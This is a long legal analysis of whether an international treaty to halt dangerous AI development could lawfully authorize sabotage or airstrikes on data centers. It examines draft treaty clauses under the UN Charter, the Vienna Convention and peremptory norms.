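# Can an International AI Treaty Lawfully Authorize Force Against Violators and Non-Parties?

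## The rules that any treaty clause on force has to satisfy

A force clause is a treaty provision that purports to permit military action, or sabotage of comparable effect, against a state or a site on its territory. Some proposals for an international treaty to halt dangerous AI development would let member states sabotage, seize or bomb data centers (the buildings that house the computers used to train AI models) used to break the treaty's rules. Some versions also cover data centers in countries that never joined. Whether such a clause could be lawful depends almost entirely on law that predates AI: the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, the general rules about treaties, and unwritten law between states.

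No AI treaty now in effect authorizes the use of force. The best-known AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. States that join agree to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to report to one another on how they do so, and to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

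### Treaties, parties and custom

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty about treaties, defines the basic terms. A treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title (convention, pact, protocol, charter). A party is a state that has accepted a treaty as binding, once the treaty has taken effect for that state. Every other state is a non-party, which the Convention calls a "third State".

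Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. Most large treaties also require ratification, a formal confirmation that in many countries needs a vote of parliament, and they take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, had no parties as of October 2026. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories that month, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states.

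Customary international law, or custom, consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. With narrow exceptions, these rules bind every state, including those that never signed a treaty on the subject.

Custom also explains why the Vienna Convention matters to countries outside it, since its drafters were mostly writing down customary rules that already existed. The Convention entered into force in 1980 and is still gaining parties; Seychelles joined in May 2026, according to the Treaty Database's entry *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*. The United States is not a party, which matters for an AI treaty because many of the largest AI developers are there. The US signed in April 1970, but the Senate never gave its consent, according to ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges. Even so, the State Department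 regards many of the provisions as customary law, and a legal page from NOAA, a US government agency, says the US "generally recognizes" the Convention as an authoritative restatement. The rules on what a treaty is, whom it binds and how to interpret it apply to the US as custom, but the procedural provisions, such as the article that sends certain disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, the UN's main court), do not.

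### The ban on force and what lies outside it

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids member states, in their international relations, from using or threatening force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the same prohibition exists in customary international law, so a government could not escape it by leaving the UN. The core of the prohibition is also a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not contract out of. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out all three points. It was written by a group of experts and is not binding, but it is a convenient recent statement of the law.

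The drafting history of Article 2(4) counts against reading its words about territorial integrity and political independence narrowly. A supporter of a force clause might argue that bombing one data center falls outside the ban because it takes no territory and topples no government. The draft from which the San Francisco conference of 1945 started simply banned force inconsistent with the organization's purposes. Australia proposed adding the words about territory and independence, and the head of its delegation, H.V. Evatt, explained that the aim was to make sure the text clearly covered the most typical form of aggression. Graham therefore treats the phrase as an important example of what the ban covers, and the ban itself as reaching every type of force between states, which would include a precise strike on a data center.

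The UN Charter's ban on force has two accepted exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Under Chapter VII, the fifteen-member Security Council may authorize force to deal with a threat to the peace, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Article 2(7) generally keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs but makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement, so a state could not block the Council merely by calling the data centers on its territory an internal matter.

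Some lists of lawful grounds for force are longer. Graham's includes action by regional organizations, but this requires Security Council approval and so is not an independent ground. It also includes rescuing nationals abroad, which would not justify force against a data center. Force for humanitarian purposes is not on the list because most states do not accept such a right, though a few, notably the United Kingdom, argue for it.

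Consent is different from all of these. When a government invites foreign troops to help it fight rebels, the troops use force on its territory, yet hardly anyone thinks they breach Article 2(4). The more common explanation is that force used with the territorial state's permission is not force against that state. Graham, for example, writes that valid consent changes the legal character of the force and puts it outside the ban. Another possible explanation is that the invitation excuses what would otherwise be a breach. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that codifies international law, uses similar language in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, where consent "precludes the wrongfulness" of an act. But the same articles do not allow such an excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, so on that reading even a routine invitation would be hard to defend.

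This distinction matters a great deal for a force clause because, if consent keeps an act outside the ban, a state that agrees to a strike on its own soil has not tried to contract out of the ban. The permission must come from the state's actual government, and it must be clear and freely given. It also covers only that state's interests, so a host government cannot waive the protection of another country's embassy or lawfully stationed troops. It is much harder to determine whether a treaty signature from years earlier still counts as permission on the day of the strike.

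### Which acts count as force

The threshold matters because a less strict rule applies below it. Agents who enforce a rule in another country without its permission normally violate its sovereignty, even if they harm no one. But states can waive that protection by treaty far more easily than they can set aside the ban on force. A clause that authorizes inspections or the freezing of bank accounts therefore raises fewer problems than one that authorizes missile strikes.

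No treaty defines "force". Graham's experts agreed that it broadly includes any act that causes human casualties or more than trivial physical damage to property. An airstrike on a data center plainly qualifies. A missile that misses may also qualify, because the test is the scale and nature of the act, not whether it happens to hit. Economic and political pressure does not count as force, although developing countries have tried over the years to include it. A ban on selling chips to a treaty violator would therefore not be force, however painful.

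In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that equipping and training an armed group inside another state breached the ban on force, while merely funding one did not. Article 2(4) would therefore still apply to treaty members that armed local saboteurs instead of sending their own soldiers. Abducting a person from foreign soil is unlawful, but states in practice do not treat it as force by itself. Graham's experts believed that states recognize some minimum level of seriousness for an act to count as force, but the experts could not agree on where it lies.

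Seizure by troops is also force, although scholars disagree about occupations that harm no people or property. Graham holds that an invasion is force even when nobody resists and nothing is damaged. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that merely sending armed forces into another state is not force, because the ban concerns harm to people, property or infrastructure, though it may be an unlawful threat. The disagreement probably matters little for data centers. If soldiers take over a site, drive out the staff and disable or remove the chips, the loss of the equipment seems to count as harm to property even on Buchan's test.

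Governments' positions have moved most in recent years on cyber sabotage. Over 100 states have now published views, individually or through a regional body, on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The usual test is scale and effects. In a 2020 statement quoted in *Use of force*, by the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE in Estonia, Australia asks whether a cyber activity's scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* gives the American examples of such effects, which are a nuclear plant meltdown, a dam opened above a populated area and crashed aircraft.

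Agnes Kasper, who heads the center's law branch, and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there, compared the positions of NATO members as of early 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports their finding that 17 allies had issued national statements, ten more had spoken only through a joint EU declaration, and five had published nothing. In all the published positions, allies judge a cyber operation by its consequences, whatever the technical means.

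States agree less about whether cyber operations that cause no physical damage can count as force. According to Buchan, a growing number accept that an operation can be force if it disables computer systems or deletes data on a scale comparable to a conventional attack. A smaller group also counts grave economic harm. Denmark gives the example of an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction and causes significant economic damage. Buchan finds this too broad, arguing that Article 2(4) is fundamentally about violence.

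China has been more reserved. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a position paper that calls on all countries to observe the Charter's principles in cyberspace, but the announcement gives no threshold for force. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European policy project, Chinese delegations are wary of dwelling on the law of force because they think doing so presupposes cyber conflict and so helps to legitimize it.

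Code that overheats a data center's chips until they fail, or wrecks its power supply, does the same damage as a small bomb, and most states with a published position would probably treat it as a use of force. If code corrupts a training run or erases a finished model but leaves the machines working, some governments would consider it force, while others would consider it only a violation of sovereignty or a prohibited intervention. A drafter therefore could not assume that a clause stays below the threshold for force because it uses the word "sabotage".

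Cyber tools also spread, so malware aimed at a data center in one country could damage a hospital network in another. Graham holds that force deliberately directed at one state is still force when it has unintended consequences in a third, but that a pure accident is not. Buchan would not require intention at all. On either view, the treaty members could end up using force against a country unconnected to the dispute.

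Article 2(4) also bars threats of force. Announcing a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Treaty members could therefore breach the Charter by invoking a force clause to threaten a particular government, even if they never used force.

### Void, overridden or not binding

A force clause can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. Suppose fifty states adopt a treaty that permits strikes on forbidden data centers, and a country outside the treaty builds one.

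If the clause conflicts with a peremptory norm, it is void and has no legal effect for anyone, no matter how many states sign the treaty. The only remedy is to rewrite the clause so that it no longer permits what the norm forbids.

Even if a clause is valid, a state cannot rely on it where it conflicts with the Charter, because Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other treaty. If the Security Council issued a binding decision ordering the fifty to stop their strikes, they could not use the AI treaty to justify continuing. A Council decision authorizing the strikes would remove this conflict.

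The clause may also not bind the target. Under the *pacta tertiis* rule, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The fifty states may be bound by their promises to one another, but the country with the data center owes them nothing under the treaty and has not permitted a strike. The lawfulness of bombing it therefore depends on the general law of force, as it would without the treaty. That country's freely given consent would remedy this.

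A single clause can have more than one of these defects, so a lawyer would check for them in order. The lawyer would start with what the AI proposals actually authorize and the legal basis they claim, then ask whether the clause is void, and then whether a party's advance consent survives its later objection. Most of the evidence on consent comes from Cyprus, the Cold War intervention treaties and the African Union. The next issues are the Charter and the Council's powers, followed by the position of states outside the treaty, whether the argument against them rests on the treaty or on custom. The lawyer would then consider private ownership of the data center before drafting a lawful clause.

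## Reading the clause: what AI treaty proposals authorize and the legal basis they claim

Two published draft treaties contain a force clause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released the first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would cause human extinction. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

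Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that experts should review any real treaty, so it would be unfair to dwell on slips in their wording. The design of their proposed treaty matters more, and the MIRI draft keeps it almost unchanged.

Both drafts ban the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability in advance, so in practice the drafts limit computation. No one may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, or give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training ("post-training"). Article XII, "Protective Actions", is the force clause.

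### What triggers a Protective Action

A member may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing ASI in violation of the treaty's main rules, or "imminently intends" to. Neither draft defines credible evidence, and a state that wants to strike doesn't need anyone else to agree beforehand that the evidence is credible.

Article XII covers only activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Article II presumes that aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without authorization, so proof of an oversized training run would be enough to establish intent. The limit is also low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A company that repeated either run without authorization once the treaty was in force would meet the test for a strike,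 whatever it meant to build. The presumption does not extend to other breaches, such as failing to register a group of chips, so the attacker would still need evidence of intent in those cases.

Both drafts also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. A state that ratified a limit of 10^24 could therefore later face a strike for exceeding a lower limit.

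The clause applies to any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party". It also requires a violation, but a state outside the treaty has no duties under it to violate. The clause presumably covers conduct that would be a violation if a member did it. Article I also restricts outsiders, by giving only members the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised.

Article XII lists four kinds of Protective Action:

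- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- interdiction or seizure of "covered chip clusters", meaning linked groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, which by definition includes power supplies and cooling equipment
- physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development

Destroying hardware is force by any of the tests described earlier, and sending troops to seize it almost certainly is too. Some of the cyber operations might fall below the threshold. The list is open-ended because it begins with "may include".

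### The limits on a Protective Action

Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should use them only as a last resort, after trade or financial sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But members can skip these earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the acting state judges whether it is in one.

Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is looser than the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm and makes no exception for "mission requirements". That law would probably apply anyway. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the drone strikes on three Amazon data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 the first documented case of deliberate targeting of commercial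 data centers in a military operation. A legal analysis on Just Security, an online forum on national security law, concludes that Iran's bombardment of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, including the data centers there, undeniably began an international armed conflict with both countries. It leaves aside whether Iran was entitled to use force at all. By the same reasoning, the law of armed conflict would apply to bombing a data center in a country that had not consented.

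A state may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. The text bans permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation. When the operation starts, or "as soon as security permits", the acting state must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targets, sets the conditions for stopping and commits the state to stop once they are met. The action must end when the treaty body certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

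Paragraph 8 imposes the heaviest obligations on the state under attack. Members promise not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat them as aggression or as a justification for force. A member would therefore be promising, years in advance, not to fight back against a lawful strike on its own territory. Only members make this promise, and it covers only strikes that meet the article's requirements. A government that considered a strike disproportionate could argue that it had never agreed to tolerate it, and the attacker would disagree.

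The Executive Council reviews each action afterward. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other breach, for instance by calling for sanctions on the attacker.

A state can still be subject to Article XII after it leaves the treaty. Article XV lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties. During those months, the state must hand over its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Under paragraph 4, a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence points to ASI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties' withdrawal clauses. They cite the UN sanctions on North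 Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedent for holding a state liable after withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues spell out these powers, which similar agreements often leave implicit, because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing the powers down also lets them state the limits. Yudkowsky and Soares expect few states to test the clause. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that governments that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, because they would not want to die either.

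### Who decides

The drafts differ most in their Executive Councils. The book's draft gives the council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected to two-year terms. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The council could therefore rule that the United States or China had broken the treaty even if that country voted against it.

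In the MIRI draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, though it may expand. Its proactive decisions require consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The council can also amend the treaty by consensus without other members' agreement, so the two countries could widen the force clause for everyone else. The book's draft normally requires all members to accept an amendment, but if the council recommends one, members that stay silent for 90 days count as accepting it.

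A strike does not need either council's approval. Under Article XI, the council may recommend Protective Actions after it finds a violation, but Article XII allows "a State Party" to act without requiring a recommendation. Any single member could therefore bomb a data center on its own assessment. The council's makeup matters mostly afterward, when the council reviews the strike. If the United States struck a smaller country under the MIRI draft, that country would need American agreement to obtain a ruling that the strike was wrongful.

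The MIRI draft also changes the book draft's provision that parties "shall not regard" a Protective Action as provocative, replacing "shall not" with "do not". Governments often avoid "shall" in documents they do not want to be legally binding. But the MIRI draft still refers to "Parties" that "have agreed" and uses "shall" elsewhere, so a court would probably read it as a treaty. If governments instead adopted it as a purely political commitment, it would create no treaty right to strike anyone.

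### Whether there is time to use the procedure

A member is supposed to be able to raise a concern and get an answer before anyone strikes. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can turn to the council. It can also request a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site, and if the council agrees, the host state must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

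Whether this is fast enough depends on the size of the data center. The drafts rate one H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second, but training uses only part of that capacity. At 40% use, one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second and sixteen perform about 6.3 × 10^15. Sixteen chips would therefore take roughly 158 million seconds, or five years, to perform 10^24 operations.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^23 operations (post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 operations (general limit) |
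| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2,000 | 35 hours | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilization, which cuts the time for 16 chips to two years. On those assumptions, 2,000 chips would reach the general limit in about six days.

The procedure works well for a small cluster. If 2,000 chips are training a new model, there is time to complain, wait five days and perhaps send inspectors, as long as someone notices the run near its start. A post-training run on the same chips could pass its limit before the first acknowledgment is due. With 100,000 chips, no step in the procedure is fast enough. Scher and colleagues write that they chose short deadlines hoping that members would wait for rulings, but that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

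The problem is less severe than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, members must declare their large data centers and accept continuous monitoring there, so inspectors might see a forbidden run being prepared. Second, a run can pass the limit without creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Even if a run could pass the limit in seven hours, catastrophe would not necessarily be seven hours away, and a state claiming self-defense would have to show how close the harm itself was.

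Article XI's procedure covers only complaints between members, so it gives a state outside the treaty no right to notice or to a period in which to explain itself. The attacker would give such a state notice only if it chose to or if general international law required it.

### The legal bases the drafts claim

Article XII relies first on self-defense. Its opening paragraph cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, describes self-defense as a right "as longstanding precedent", and states that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act pre-emptively. The members also declare that ASI development anywhere would threaten all of them. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. Whether states can widen Article 51 by agreeing among themselves on what counts as a threat depends on the Charter.

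In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as an example of international law that codifies protective action. But Chapter VII empowers the Security Council, not individual states. Under the draft, appealing to the Council is one of several steps a treaty member might try before acting alone. Article XII does not prevent the strike if the Council refuses or a permanent member vetoes, so Chapter VII does not support the clause as written.

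Neither draft clearly claims the consent of the state under attack. Consent would be the natural legal basis for striking a member, since force used with a state's consent generally falls outside the ban on force. The drafts could have included each party's consent to specified operations on its own territory under specified conditions. Instead, they "authorize" members to act and forbid the target to retaliate. Consent to force must be clear. A lawyer could argue that a state that accepts both provisions has consented by implication, but that argument would be open to dispute just when members were about to use force.

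A treaty can have strong enforcement without a force clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI draft models much of its dispute procedure, allows recommended measures such as sanctions and sends serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on reporting and peaceful settlement. Even the two drafts contain milder penalties in Article XI, which lets the council order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Without Article XII and the paragraph that extends it to former members, the drafts would still be strict treaties but raise few questions about the use of force.

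### The strikes on Iran as precedent

The MIRI commentary's main modern example is the campaign against Iran's nuclear program, which included sanctions, sabotage and finally airstrikes. It also cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Scher and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they cite precedents to show that something is feasible, not that it will work. These cases show that governments sometimes bomb facilities they fear. A legal precedent also requires that states accept the practice as law, so it matters what the attackers claimed and how other governments responded.

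Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation or offered a legal justification for it. Many commentators argue that it was a use of force, but no state has said so, according to *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Stuxnet is therefore poor evidence that states accept a right to use force in this way.

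The June 2025 strikes were open, and governments took legal positions on them that fell far short of general acceptance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States followed nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense under Article 51. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, shared the aim of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon but said the American strikes had no legal basis.

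The June 2025 strikes on Iran are also a weak model for an AI treaty because the United States did not argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permitted them. Iran was a party to the treaty, and other governments had accused it for years of breaking its nuclear obligations. But the United States claimed self-defense, a justification whose validity does not depend on any treaty. The strikes therefore bear on how far self-defense extends, but they do not show that a treaty can authorize force against a state that violates it.

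The larger American war on Iran in 2026 may be an even weaker precedent. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the US administration explicitly gave up any pretense of complying with the law. Earlier administrations had at least offered doctrines, such as preventive self-defense, that other states could accept or reject. If this critic's account is right, the war did little to build a legal rule, because the administration claimed no right that other states could accept as law.

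### Proposals to strike without a treaty right

The 2025 drafts put into treaty language a position Yudkowsky took in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted an international agreement that would be enforced even against countries outside it, but he made no legal argument for enforcing it against them.

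Other writers treat sabotage as part of ordinary rivalry between powers. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence, analogous to nuclear deterrence, that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project by quietly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centers. They argued that the AI superpowers are already in this position. Their prediction may be sound, but it does not give states a legal right to carry out the sabotage. Publicly threatening to attack data centers can also breach the UN Charter.

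The most recent proposal is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its executive summary recommends that American policymakers simulate the circumstances in which Washington would step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The full report adds that if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead, Washington should consider extreme actions such as military strikes on the data centers that train and run the system, possibly before China had AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, reports wide criticism of the idea as reckless. The entry's title overstates the report's position, which is that Washington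 should consider strikes, not that it should carry them out.

Such a strike would be hard to defend legally because its purpose would be to stop a rival from getting ahead. The treaty drafts at least hold the attacker to the same limits as the target. An American government acting under them would have given up its own large training runs. That might make other states more sympathetic, but it would not make the strike lawful.

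There is still little legal writing on AI and force. The Lieber Institute's study argues that most cyber sabotage of a rival's AI work would not amount to force, so a state would not need to invoke self-defense, but other rules of international law would still apply. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, directly addresses the use of force against rogue AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, address the wider need for international regulation.

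### Four test cases

The drafts treat every target alike, but international law does not. Suppose that one of these treaties is in force and that a data center with 2,000 H100s is two weeks from passing the general training limit. A member state proposes to bomb it. The Security Council has authorized nothing. The answer may differ in each of the following cases:

1. The data center is in a member state whose government is running the project in breach of the treaty. That government ratified Article XII but now objects to any strike.
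2. The host state used to be a member. It gave twelve months' notice and left, but kept its chips. Article XV(4) provides that it remains subject to attack.
3. The host state never joined. It has consistently refused to accept the treaty's limits, and Article XII nevertheless claims to cover it.
4. A private company runs the data center against the wishes of the host government. The government agrees to let the foreign state destroy the site, and the company objects.

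## Checking whether the ban on force makes the clause void

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm that emerges later. Article 53 is the greater danger to a force clause, because the ban on force is decades older than any AI treaty.

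Few treaties have ever failed this test. The fullest guide to it is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 non-binding conclusions with commentary. The Commission argues that cases are rare because states do not generally conclude treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, not because they reject the rule that such treaties are void. A treaty that openly allowed its members to bomb non-parties would test that rule unusually directly.

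### How a rule becomes peremptory

A peremptory norm must meet two criteria. It must be a rule of general international law, meaning one that applies to all states. The international community of states as a whole must also accept that nobody may derogate from it and that only a later norm of the same rank can change it. A rule's importance does not prove either point. The ILC requires acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states, though not all, and looks for evidence in government statements, legal opinions, treaties, UN resolutions and national court decisions. Rulings of international courts help show what states accept, and scholars' writings carry less weight. The views of companies and campaign groups do not count as acceptance.

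Under these criteria, fifty states cannot create a new exception to a peremptory ban by ratifying an AI treaty among themselves. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, argues that the peremptory norm must change before the other rules on force, or along with them. Supporters of a force clause would therefore have to win over the very large majority of states that the criteria require by the time they concluded the treaty. They might also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, notes that scholars consider these norms unusually resistant to change and the way they change uncertain, even enigmatic.

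### The evidence that the ban on force is peremptory

In its 1966 commentary on the draft that became Article 53, the ILC called the Charter's law on the use of force "a conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. Its examples of void treaties included one that contemplated an unlawful use of force.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ quoted the ILC's statement and noted that both governments took the same view. The court's own view is less clear. Green, in *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, thinks the court agreed, but acknowledges that other scholars read the passage as merely reporting the ILC's opinion. Individual judges have been clearer. Judge Elaraby, for example, wrote in a 2004 separate opinion that states universally recognize the ban as peremptory.

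Statements by governments count for more, and one from the United States is close to the issue here. In December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, wrote that if the Soviet Union's treaty with Afghanistan really did support such an intervention, it would be void because it conflicted with the peremptory norm in Article 2(4). Pakistan told the General Assembly in the same year that the principle of non-use of force was *jus cogens*, the Latin term for peremptory law. In 2002 Britain's highest court refused to give legal effect to acts resulting from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which the ILC describes as a breach of the peremptory norm on the use of force.

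The annex to the ILC's 2022 conclusions is the main evidence for a narrower norm, but it offers little support. It lists eight peremptory norms, including the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, but on force it includes only "the prohibition of aggression". Aggression usually means the more serious unlawful uses of force, so a lawyer defending a force clause could argue that states remain free to agree to less serious uses. However, the ILC was listing norms it had named in earlier work. It kept the earlier wording, did not apply its own two criteria and added that other peremptory norms may exist. Its commentary on the aggression entry also cites the 1966 statement about force in general. Governments have not clearly endorsed the list either. In a draft resolution, the UN General Assembly (2023) would only take note of the conclusions and annex, along with the range of comments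 on them.

The evidence therefore suggests that the peremptory norm covers more than aggression. But most of these statements are a sentence or two long and do not define the norm's limits.

### How a peremptory ban can have exceptions

States may not derogate from a peremptory norm, yet the UN Charter allows force in self-defense and with Security Council authorization. Green illustrates the difficulty with the North Atlantic Treaty, in which NATO's members promise to help an ally that suffers an armed attack, using armed force if they think it necessary. Hardly anyone believes that this treaty is void, but it would be if every use of force breached a peremptory norm.

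Part of the difficulty is that "derogation" has two meanings. Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, finds that some scholars mean an agreement by a few states to set a general rule aside among themselves, while most mean any rule that makes lawful what the peremptory norm forbids. Johnston prefers the majority's meaning, which leaves no room for true exceptions, and so concludes that self-defense and authorized force must lie outside what the norm prohibits. The ambiguity does not help drafters of a force clause, because a clause that permits otherwise unlawful force fits both meanings. It is an agreement among a few states, and it purports to make forbidden conduct lawful.

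Treating only aggression as peremptory would avoid the puzzle, since lawful self-defense is never aggression. But it would not save much of Article XII, the force clause in the two AI drafts. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombing of another state's territory, although the Security Council may decide that a particular incident was not grave enough. Covert sabotage of a cooling system might fall short of aggression, but Article XII also authorizes military strikes, so it could still conflict with the norm.

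Erika de Wet, whose list of peremptory norms the ILC discusses, counts the right of self-defense itself as a peremptory norm. If she is right, the AI drafts have a further problem, because members promise not to answer "measured" Protective Actions with force. States could not lawfully give up their right of self-defense, so they could not make that promise about a strike that amounted to an unlawful armed attack. The promise would avoid this problem only if the strike was lawful for some other reason, such as genuine consent.

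Other scholars include the exceptions in the norm itself. Green quotes Ulf Linderfalk, who argued in 2007 that a correct description of the norm has to account for them. Alexander Orakhelashvili treats the whole body of law on the use of force as peremptory. Green objects that this would include minor duties, such as reporting self-defense to the Security Council, which a state can neglect without making its use of force unlawful.

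Green also tries to write a norm that contains only the main exceptions, but each version has problems. One that refers to the Charter's articles omits the customary requirements that self-defense be necessary and proportionate. Adding them makes the norm long and still doesn't settle whether a state may strike before an attack, on which governments disagree. Such a detailed norm would also prevent the law of self-defense from changing until states agreed on a new peremptory norm. Butchard adds in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* that the Security Council's powers cannot be peremptory, because they would not bind a state outside the UN.

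Johnston (2021) avoids most of these difficulties. Johnston argues that the peremptory norm on force, if there is one, is the customary rule against non-consensual force that is neither validly authorized under the Charter nor lawful self-defense. The ordinary rules on self-defense and authorization set the limits of this norm but are not part of it, so they do not need peremptory status.

The Charter's drafting history supports a similar view. When Norway raised concerns at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the British delegate answered that the text did not contemplate force beyond UN action and self-defense. The drafting committee then recorded that self-defense remained "admitted and unimpaired". Butchard concludes that Article 2(4) banned all unilateral force but never all force. He also cites Helmersen, who concludes that consent, too, can make force lawful only as part of the rule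 itself, not as an outside excuse. Butchard objects that Helmersen does not show where Article 2(4) contains this element of consent. Butchard finds it in the references to territorial integrity and political independence.

Johnston's version seems the most convincing because it explains why NATO's treaty is valid without rewriting the norm. It also distinguishes that treaty from the AI drafts. An armed attack triggers NATO's promise, while an oversized training run is enough under Article XII. Johnston's norm allows force based on consent, self-defense or Charter authorization, but not force that a group of states authorizes for itself in another treaty.

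Green argues that scholars have accepted the ban's peremptory status too readily, not that the ban lacks it. Peremptory norms, in Green's view, depend on the consent of states, as shown by their practice, and repetition by writers cannot replace that consent. Green has particular doubts about threats, because governments often threaten force without legal objection. A clause that only let members threaten a strike might therefore breach the Charter without being void. If Green's wider doubts are justified, Article 53 may not apply to a force clause at all. Even then, the clause would not make a strike lawful, because the Charter's ban would still prevail over the treaty.

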